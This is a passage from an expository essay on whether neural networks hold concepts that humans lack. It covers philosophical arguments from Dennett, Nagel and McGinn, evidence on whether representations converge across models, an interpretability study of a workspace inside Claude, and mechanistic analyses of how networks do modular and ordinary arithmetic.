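On this view, a machine that we can predict in this way has beliefs of its own, however it arrives at them. Dennett still thinks its internal organisation matters. A thermostat has a state we might call a belief that the room is too cold, but if we wired it to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states would become harder to fit to anything except heating a room, and Dennett would then say that it had beliefs about heat. Rich beliefs require a rich internal organisation, but he gave no reason to think that this organisation must resemble ours.

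Someone who takes the stance has to state the beliefs they attribute, so they can find only beliefs they are able to state. Those beliefs also need not match the distinctions inside the machine. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can sum up a language model's choices in a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it, without having found the internal states that produce the choices. Dennett himself warned that words can be more exact than the belief they express, and gave the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. His argument gives us a reason to take a machine's beliefs seriously, but no reason to think that there are or aren't concepts that humans lack, whether for now or for ever.

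### Nagel on limited minds, and on bats

Thomas Nagel thought that reality might well extend beyond anything humans could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out his argument from *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel considered people whose mental development stops permanently at about the level of a nine-year-old, and who can never grasp certain truths that others can. He argued that other beings might be as far beyond us as we are beyond these people. He thought it would be odd if the universe happened to contain only what people of roughly our abilities can think about.

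This comparison makes it plausible that there are concepts humans can never grasp, but it does not identify any. Edward also objects that Nagel named Davidson as an opponent but never answered his argument from Tarski. The intuition that there must be more than we can conceive doesn't refute Davidson, because his argument gives a reason to distrust that intuition.

Edward adds an example that makes the dispute less stark. A child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign. The adults say the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show the child how on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are, so no concept is missing, but still can't follow the explanation. Tests show that the child will only ever follow simpler positions. Similarly, a superior being could state a truth in words we know, and we might never understand it. Davidson could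 accept this, because he denied only that there are truths our language cannot express.

The same goes for neural networks. Each step is a multiplication, an addition or another operation that a pupil could learn, but nobody can follow billions of them. The number of steps alone makes a network hard to understand, whether or not its concepts are foreign to us.

Nagel's best-known example, the bat, is about experience rather than concepts. Nagel (1974) points out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that most bats perceive by sonar, and that we have no reason to think sonar feels like anything we can experience or imagine. Scientists can use ordinary concepts to explain how a bat judges an insect's distance and size from its echoes, but they don't know how the perception feels to the bat. Nagel drew a similar distinction when he said that a Martian without sight could understand lightning as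 a physical event, but not how it looks to us. A distinction inside a neural network is like the physical event, since anyone with the right tools can study it from outside.

Nagel allowed that humans might partly understand even another creature's experience. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and a person who knew what that was like might roughly imagine having a bat's sonar.

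Nagel remarks in passing in the bat essay that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everybody before Georg Cantor discovered them in the nineteenth century. This shows that a fact can exist before anyone has the concept for it. Nagel also suggests that the structure of our minds may rule out some concepts however long our species lasts. His support for this second claim comes from the example of the bat, which concerns experience. Cantor's numbers cannot support it, because people did learn about them.

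### McGinn on closed minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. A mind can be closed to one property and open to another, and a property is no less real because some minds cannot grasp it. For example, monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real.

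McGinn also described a mind that works as Hume thought human minds do, with every idea a copy of some sense impression. Such a mind could watch ice melt and iron rust, and might well feel that something needed explaining. But it could never reach the explanation, because it has never perceived an atom and so could never form the concept of one. McGinn argued that human minds don't have this particular limit, but that they must still work in some particular way, which may not be good enough for every problem we can recognise. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, but that we cannot grasp what it is. Looking inward, for example, shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain.

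Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of understanding. One is having a true theory of something, and the other is grasping a theory intuitively. People can intuitively grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, and they can have a true theory without grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians, for instance, prove theorems about spaces with a hundred dimensions, which none of them can picture. McGinn's evidence is mostly that every proposed explanation of consciousness leaves us baffled. At best, this suggests that the true theory would baffle us too, not that we could never find it. If Vlerick and Boudry are right, McGinn's argument supports only a concept that humans could learn in part, rather than one they could never have.

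The comparison with monkeys is also weaker than it looks, because monkeys have no writing, mathematics or laboratories, and people needed all of these to infer the electron from what they could see. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Locke's apparent mistake is a reason to be careful about saying where the limits of human thought are, though it doesn't prove that there are none.

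*Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, summarizes his view that we are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way", and adds that these may amount to the same thing. For machines the two differ, because a system might outperform us using concepts we share, or might be no smarter than we are but use concepts we lack.

### Xeno-representations

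Pierucci and colleagues make this distinction when they define a xeno-representation. They separate it from three other ways in which an AI system could be alien:

- It could be more capable than people. A program that proves theorems nobody else can prove may do so with concepts that every mathematician knows.
- It could have foreign goals. People can describe a goal perfectly well without sharing it.
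- It could have ideas that are unlikely to occur to humans. Scientists can still understand and test such an idea once somebody has stated it.

A xeno-representation is a distinction that a model represents and uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. The definition uses three sets. M contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H contains those members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. X contains the rest:

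X = M \ H

If a model used 1,000 distinctions and people could adequately describe 950 of them, the other 50 would be xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model doesn't represent belong to none of the three sets. X might be empty, since H might include everything in M.

A concept can be new to humans and still be translatable. Nobody has met a mermaid, but we understand the idea because we know what women and fish are. Pierucci and colleagues offer a more promising hypothetical example of an untranslatable concept. A single pattern in a model responds to a deceptive promise, to a piece of music that seems about to end but continues, to an exception that changes what a law means, to a late step that changes a program's result, and to a picture whose most striking object turns out to be part of the background. People who described the pattern as tracking "surprise" would have learned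 only part of the concept if the pattern ignored many other surprises and the model's later steps depended on which ones it ignored.

The definition sets no standard for how good a description must be to count as adequate, and whether this pattern belongs to H or to X depends on that standard. The definition also leaves open whether humans lack the concept today or could never have it. Pierucci and colleagues introduce the idea by contrast with things that humans *can* conceive, which suggests that they mean a permanent limit. Yet they hope that research will bring partial translation and, where possible, full understanding, which would move a representation from X to H. One of their own illustrations, a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling, fits the definition badly. They say that people could describe the pattern completely once they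 had found it, so by their definition it would then belong to H.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that there are many useful ways to divide up the world, and that human needs and brains have influenced which ones we use. It also suggests that advanced systems are unlikely to have strange concepts of dogs and chairs, because the features people use to recognise such things may be the best ones available. Strange concepts are more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. But people learned those better concepts, so this history mainly supports expecting machines to have concepts we lack for now, rather than concepts we cannot translate.

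### Counting descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that compares the number of distinctions possible inside a network with the number of finite descriptions.

A network could be in many different states at one point of its computation. Any way of sorting these states into two groups, "in" and "out", is a *property*. "The model is representing Paris" picks out one property, and an arbitrary selection of states is another. A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. We can list all such strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The list never ends, but every string has a numbered place in it, so the strings are *countable*. Since each description picks out at most one property, the properties we can describe are countable too.

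If there are infinitely many states, the properties are not countable. Cantor's method shows why. Suppose that somebody claims to have listed every property as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Choose a series of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and record whether each one is in or out of each property:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **in** | out | in |
| P₂ | in | **in** | out |
| P₃ | out | out | **out** |
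| D | out | out | in |

Reversing the entries on the diagonal gives a new property, D. D differs from P₁ over z₁, from P₂ over z₂, and so on for every property on the list, so D is not on the list. Any other list would also omit some property. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description.

The proof is sound, but it shows much less about minds than it seems to. D can be described as the property that differs from each listed property in one state, but only by somebody who can specify the whole list, which takes a richer language than the original. That richer language will leave out other properties. So every language leaves out some properties, but it does not follow that any particular property is beyond every language.

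The argument applies to more than artificial networks. If we treat the voltages in a brain as continuous quantities, a brain also has infinitely many possible states and more properties than anyone could describe. The same is true of the column of mercury in a thermometer. Yet nobody concludes from this that thermometers or other people have untranslatable concepts.

Real networks also have only finitely many states, because computers store each number with limited precision. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and base the gap on complexity instead of number. With N states there are 2^N properties, so a toy network with 16 states has 65,536. A list of 4,000 activations at 16 bits each has up to 2^64,000 states. If every property of those states had its own description, most descriptions would need about as many bits as there are states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable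 universe.

But a trained network cannot use most of those properties either. They are arbitrary selections of states, not representations. Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether trained models have any representations that fall outside human concepts. We can add that a network is a file of weights with a program to run it, so any distinction it computes has a finite description. That description consists of the file, the program and a statement of which result means that a case belongs to the category. For a network with ten billion 16-bit weights, it comes to about 20 gigabytes, and nobody could understand the distinction by reading it.

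Researchers can therefore describe a property without having a concept of it. They could pick out "the states in which pattern 512 is stronger than 0.3" and have no idea what the pattern is for. Pierucci and colleagues rely on this distinction, since they want researchers to locate and manipulate xeno-representations before anyone can interpret them. Any xeno-representation found this way would have a finite description, so it would not be one of the properties that the proof shows to be indescribable. The proof does not establish that there is a concept humans lack now, let alone one they could never have.

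Interpretability research has mostly found familiar concepts inside language models, but this is weak evidence against the existence of concepts humans cannot translate. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most of the research methods look for a concept that a person has already chosen.

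## Evidence that neural networks become organised like human minds

Researchers may keep finding familiar concepts in neural networks because they look for them. It may also be that any system that copes with the same world as humans has to draw many of the same distinctions. A fox that hunts rabbits and a program that labels photographs both do better if they treat rabbits seen from the front and from the side as the same kind of thing. If such pressures are strong enough, capable systems will represent the world in similar ways whatever they are made of, and most of a machine's concepts will have human counterparts.

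In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. A photograph of a rabbit and a sentence about it both depend on the same rabbit, so a network trained only on pictures could learn much the same things about rabbits as one trained only on text. The hypothesis also predicts that more capable networks will be more alike, because far fewer representations work for thousands of tasks than for just telling rabbits from cars.

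Most of the evidence is about whether networks agree with one another, because that is easiest to test. Showing that they agree with people, or process information the way people do, requires other evidence.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Nobody can compare the activations of two networks number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Researchers instead give both networks the same items and check whether they treat the same ones as similar. One measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, starts by finding the k items whose activations are closest to a given item in each network. It then counts how many items appear on both lists, divides by k, and averages the result over all n items:

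score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (number of neighbours of item i that both networks share) / k

Suppose a language model reads five words and a vision model sees five matching pictures. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but imagine that each contains only one. The language model has cat at 0, dog at 1, horse at 3, car at 10 and bus at 12. The vision model has them at 0, 2, 8, 12 and 15. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

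| Item | Language model | Vision model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | car, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Car | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Bus | car, horse | car, horse | 2 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.9, but two unrelated networks would average 0.5 by chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbours counted for each item and n is the number of items. In the tests of the Platonic hypothesis, with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts, the chance level is about 0.01.

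The measure leaves out how far apart things are. For example, the dog is twice as far from the horse as from the cat in the language model and three times as far in the vision model, but its neighbours are the same in both. The most common measure that takes account of such differences is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares the strengths of all the similarities in one network with those in the other.

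### What the networks agree on

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better. Gröger and colleagues showed that part of this trend could be an artefact of size, because better models also tend to be bigger. Longer activation vectors raise similarity measures such as CKA even when two networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 30 and 24 layers, that means picking the highest of 720 scores, which may be high by chance.

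To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture went with the wrong text, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gave them a threshold that unrelated networks would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.20, for example, an observed score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

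Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close neighbours, but found little evidence that networks converge on overall geometry, or even on the distances between neighbours. The original claim was stronger, although *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

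*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours compares small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA compares the whole collection and takes distances into account. The paper therefore adds a measure that compares the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, it finds the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the items, then counts how many links the two networks share. In the example above, both networks link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to bus, so they agree completely. After the same correction for size, more capable models still agreed more on this measure. When the distances also had to match, the trend faded both within neighbourhoods and across the whole collection. Networks therefore seem to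 be converging on which things belong together, and much less on how similar things are.

Even this agreement may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the test with a million items instead of 1,024 and found a much weaker tendency for better language models to match vision models more closely. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a spaniel picture may be other animals, but in a huge one they are probably other spaniels, so two networks have to make much finer distinctions to agree.

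The test material also matters. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. However, a vision model and a language model agree much less than two vision models or two language models do. This supports a modest version of the convergence thesis, in which networks that learn from different material group things in similar ways but keep much that is specific to their training.

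### Comparing networks with people

Testing whether neural networks are organised like human minds requires human data, because networks could resemble each other without resembling people. If two networks both placed horses next to cars, they would match each other but differ from anyone who groups horses with dogs. They might even share a distinction for which humans have no concept.

Some of the evidence comes from judgments of similarity. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues showed language models sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 everyday objects, and asked which was least like the other two. A small number of dimensions could account for the models' 4.7 million answers. People could interpret most of these dimensions, and the models grouped objects much as people do. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) likewise reports that the meanings vision and language models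 share reflect subtle distinctions that people also make.

Other data come from brain recordings. If networks and brains are converging on one picture of reality, better networks should resemble brains more. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore predicts that models will match brain activity more closely if they are larger, are trained on a wider range of tasks, or learn from several kinds of data. The activations of ordinary language models sometimes account for activity in the brain's high-level visual areas better than those of vision models do, a result that *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* cites and that fits the general idea.

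Such results depend heavily on the test. Models resembled people much less when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to list their own associations. A model can much more easily answer as a person would when asked which of a hammer, a saw and a banana is the odd one out, because almost any useful grouping of objects separates tools from fruit.

### A workspace inside Claude

Two minds could represent the same things but use those representations differently, so similar representations do not show that a network is organised like a human mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, examines organisation directly. It draws on *global workspace theory*, which holds that the human brain contains many specialised systems that work mostly on their own and without our awareness. According to the theory,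 we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read, and we can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues investigate whether some of Claude's representations play the role of this workspace. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

People can report what is in their workspace, so Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns that make a model ready to say a particular word. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, relies on slopes. If raising a number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the last layer by 0.02, the slope is 2. A Jacobian is a table of all such slopes. For each layer, the researchers calculated the slopes from its activation to the final activations at the same position in the text and at every later position. They then averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 pieces of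 text:

J = average of (change in a final activation ÷ small change in this layer's activation)

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and treat the result as a final activation, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern can have effects specific to one text. A pattern for "spider" may promote "eight" when the question is about legs, but its most consistent effect across texts will be to make the model more likely to say "spider".

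The method gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own pattern in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations one can build from a few of these patterns the *J-space*. They tested it for five properties of the human workspace, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several tests they swapped one word's pattern for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Property | Test | Result |
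|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Ask the model to think of a sport, then exchange "soccer" for "rugby" | The model names rugby |
| The model can summon it | Ask the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the readout |
| The model reasons with it | Exchange the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes to match in 70 per cent of trials |
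| Many processes can use it | Exchange one concept for another in 16 kinds of question, such as France for China when asking for the capital or the language | The answer changes to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger exchange |
| Routine work does without it | Exchange "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Asked for a famous author in that language, the model names Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it continues the passage in fluent Spanish |

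One of the two-step questions is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Exchanging the patterns for the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging those for the numbers, by a median of about 17 per cent. The model apparently identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the exchange of animals had changed the answer directly, because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

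The researchers also tested whether any pattern for the same concept would have worked as well as one in the J-space. They found the pattern for the unspoken middle step by a method that did not use the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Over 90 questions, exchanging the inside part changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the outside part did so in only 28 per cent, although that part was much larger. This fell to 6 per cent when they stopped the exchange of the outside part from affecting the relevant contents of the J-space.

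In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position across a range of layers. The most severe version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but barely affected the model's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or to answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in the workspace.

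The J-space is a small part of what goes on in the model, and never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. It typically holds about 25 patterns at once, though many of them relate to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any point. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens finds almost nothing that a person can interpret.

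The other 90 per cent of the variation is not necessarily more important, since much of it seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. But some of it is useful. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it counts the characters and breaks each line at about the right place. The count appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked about it, and changing it then changed the model's answer. People also do many things without being able to say how, so this division is itself a similarity. But the similarity is in the role of the workspace, and leaves open whether the processing outside it is at all like ours.

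### How much it resembles the human workspace

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory the study relies on. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark. They see close parallels with the human mind in what the model can report, how little the workspace holds, how widely other parts of the network use its contents, and how deliberate reasoning is separated from routine work. Nobody designed the model to have a workspace, and they suggest that one may be a universal solution for systems that have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results.

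They also describe several differences:

- The theory predicts that the brain's workspace depends on special neurons with long connections. The J-space has no units of its own, and consists of patterns across units that also do other work.
- Brain activity keeps itself going through loops. A transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, although its many layers, and its habit of reading back its own output, may partly make up for this.
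- Claude has no body, and a conversation does not change its long-term connections, so it has no lasting memory of events.
- Human memory for the recent past fades quickly, whereas Claude can look back at any earlier token in the conversation equally well.

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache also complained that a feature they call *ignition* was missing. When a faint image is just strong enough for a person to notice, brain activity tends to jump to one of two states, seen or unseen, instead of settling in between. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the model mixtures of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation varied with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it was nearly always close to the activation for one country or the other. This looks like ignition, though it happens across layers rather than over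 time.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains two other invited responses. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, think there is strong evidence that some representations are available for both reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little connection between them. The lens selects patterns for their influence on later words, so their influence is not very surprising. Butlin and colleagues also note that the theory describes a workspace that connects separate specialised systems, and that nobody has shown that the model contains such systems.

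The third response, also posted on the forum LessWrong, is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the workings of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and accepts that language models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. He declines to judge whether this memory resembles a global workspace, and gives a simpler explanation of why it exists. A network that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere. If many later processes might need a result, storing it in one format that they can all use is efficient, just as programmers agree on standard ways for parts of a program to exchange data.

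Nanda also regards the lens as a rough approximation that will miss concepts with no single token and sometimes show things that are not there. He expects it to be more useful for suggesting what a model is doing than for confirming it. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts made no sense to them. These may be noise, concepts that take more than one token to name, or real content that the researchers failed to recognise. Because the lens gives its results as words from human languages, it is badly suited to finding concepts that humans lack, so the study cannot show how common such concepts are.

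### Inherited or rediscovered?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so if they group objects as we do, they may have copied us. The similarity would then be poor evidence that any capable mind must be organised like ours. The same objection applies to comparisons with brain activity, because human writing reflects how human brains divide up the world.

The objection seems right about the contents of Claude's workspace. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers before the model answered in Chinese. A mind that had never learned human language would have no such representation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words dominate the workspace because the model can only produce words, and they predict that a model that also produces pictures could develop a visual part.

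It is less clear that the workspace itself is inherited. It exists before developers train the model to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. The model could inherit it from human texts, which record the reasoning of beings who have a workspace. But if Nanda is right that shared storage is simply efficient, a network that learned multi-step tasks without human text should develop something similar. Finding shared storage in such a network would be much stronger evidence for convergence than finding it in Claude.

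The vision models in the Platonic tests partly answer the objection. Two of the five model families that Gröger and colleagues used, MAE and DINOv2, learn from pictures without labels or captions, so they cannot have copied human descriptions. But people chose what to photograph and how to frame it, so their photographs show dogs and weddings far more often than patches of bare soil.

Game-playing programs are a better test. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside it. Many of these concepts, such as material balance, king safety and piece mobility, came from the formula that the conventional chess program Stockfish used to evaluate positions. The researchers trained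 simple probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's activations at many points during its training.

The probes could predict many of the concepts, and generally became more accurate as AlphaZero learned. McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best accounted for AlphaZero's evaluations of positions. Material mattered early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later, roughly the order in which people learn them. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in chess manuals. Since AlphaZero had no human games to copy, these concepts must be useful for playing chess well, not just a human tradition.

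AlphaZero's choice of openings developed somewhat differently from that of human players. In recorded games, nearly all players at first opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other openings became popular later. AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and narrowed its choice as it improved.

The study has two weaknesses. Probes alone cannot show that AlphaZero uses these concepts. Also, the researchers tested only for concepts that people already had, so they could not have found any that people lack. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues addressed the first problem in a study of Leela Chess Zero, another program that learned from self-play. They found that when its network chooses a move, it also represents moves likely to be good later in the game. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.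 Interfering with activations on the squares involved in those future moves damaged the network's choice much more than interfering with other squares. The network therefore looks ahead, as human players do, although nobody programmed it to and it did not learn from human games.

Chess is a narrow domain with rules that people invented, so it is a limited guide to how a mind would divide up nature. Even in chess, AlphaZero's concepts only partly match human ones. Other researchers later found some that were new to grandmasters.

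## Evidence that neural networks solve problems in their own ways

A neural network can draw many of the same distinctions as people but use them differently. It may follow a procedure that nobody taught it, but that people can describe once someone has found it. It may use familiar concepts but give them different weight. Or it may rely on a concept with no human counterpart, which Pierucci and colleagues call a xeno-representation. Researchers have worked out several unfamiliar procedures in detail and measured differences in weighting in many models. The evidence for concepts with no human counterpart is much weaker, and the "alien" representations claimed in a chess study have simpler explanations.

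### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer trained on clock arithmetic turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A pupil working out 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock would probably add the numbers to get 15 and then subtract 12 to get 3.

The hours on a clock face are 30 degrees apart, so 7 is at 210 degrees from the top and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn of 360 plus another 90. A hand that turns 450 degrees stops in the same place as one that turns 90, at the 3, so there is no need to subtract 12. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts adding angles in this way with adding lengths, as on a slide rule.

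The network has no hand to turn. It stores each angle as two numbers, a cosine and a sine, which give the point's height above the centre of the dial and its distance to the right. It then combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210 and 240 degrees the results are 0 and 1, so the new point is level with the centre and on the far right, at 3. To turn this into an answer, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

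score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its largest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a = 7 and b = 8, the answer 3 gives an angle of 360 degrees and scores 1. The neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the answer 9, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

The real network worked on a dial with 113 hours instead of 12. Neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that was off by one would score 0.998 and could easily be mistaken for the right answer, which scores 1. Using five dials at once avoids this problem. Moving from one number to the next takes 14 of these 3-degree steps on one dial, and 35, 41, 42 or 52 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every dial, for a total of 5. If all five dials counted equally, an answer that was one too high would score a total of about −2.

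Nanda and colleagues identified this method by examining the network's weights and activations, where they found the same few wave patterns throughout. The weights that produce the final scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five dials. Of the 512 units in the main layer, 433 closely followed a formula that involved a single dial, and replacing their activity with the formula did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the dials from the final scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

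The network first memorised the sums it was trained on, which were 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. This took about 1,400 passes. It kept getting most of the other sums wrong until about 10,000 passes, when it rather suddenly got nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five dials and found that the rotation method had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before this jump. Barez and colleagues regard this as the most complete demonstration so far of how understanding a finished mechanism can help researchers follow its development. It also shows that a network can change how it solves a problem while its test results stay the same.

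### One method or several?

Other networks learn clock arithmetic differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied one that also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. For 7 and 8, this point lies in the direction of half past seven. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 3 on a clock, as 7 and 8 do, has its halfway point on the line that runs from half past seven through the centre to half past one. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line closest to the halfway point. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices.

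The method has a weakness. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, like 1 and 7, their halfway point is the centre, which lies on all the lines at once. The formula for the score reflects this:

score(c) = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The first factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8 but 0 for 1 and 7, so every possible answer to 1 + 7 gets the same score. The network makes up for this by using several circles of different kinds. It got 33 per cent of the sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91 per cent when they left it three.

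The design of a network affects which method it learns. The rotation method has to multiply one input by the other, which is easy with attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between positions. Zhong and colleagues had held attention constant in the network that learned the Pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values that the remaining components can easily produce. Marr made a similar point about hardware, although these networks differed in their software.

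At a more abstract level, the two methods are versions of the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares both with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. The networks match the theorem only approximately, because their groups have no sharp boundaries.

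Clock multiplication long looked much harder to explain. Earlier analyses had found waves of nearly every frequency in the networks that learned it, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the researchers' own tool, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a tool that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the method turns out to be a relative of the slide rule. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

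| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

On a seven-hour clock, 2 is the second power of 3 and 4 is the fourth. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the exponents to get 6, then looks up the sixth power of 3, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 = 8, which is one hour past 7. The networks add the exponents by rotation. Mathematicians already knew this procedure, but it had looked foreign because researchers analyzed it with the wrong tool.

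All these networks are tiny and their task is artificial, so they show only that a network can solve a problem in an unfamiliar way and that people can fully understand how it does so.

### How language models add

Language models also do arithmetic by methods nobody designed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. It uses two parallel paths, one of which estimates the total at about 92. The other works only on the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two results leave 95 as the only sensible answer.

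The researchers found that the pattern for "6 plus 9" was active well outside arithmetic exercises. For example, it was active when the model had to supply the year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced the pattern with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, so the model uses this pattern to work out the last digit.

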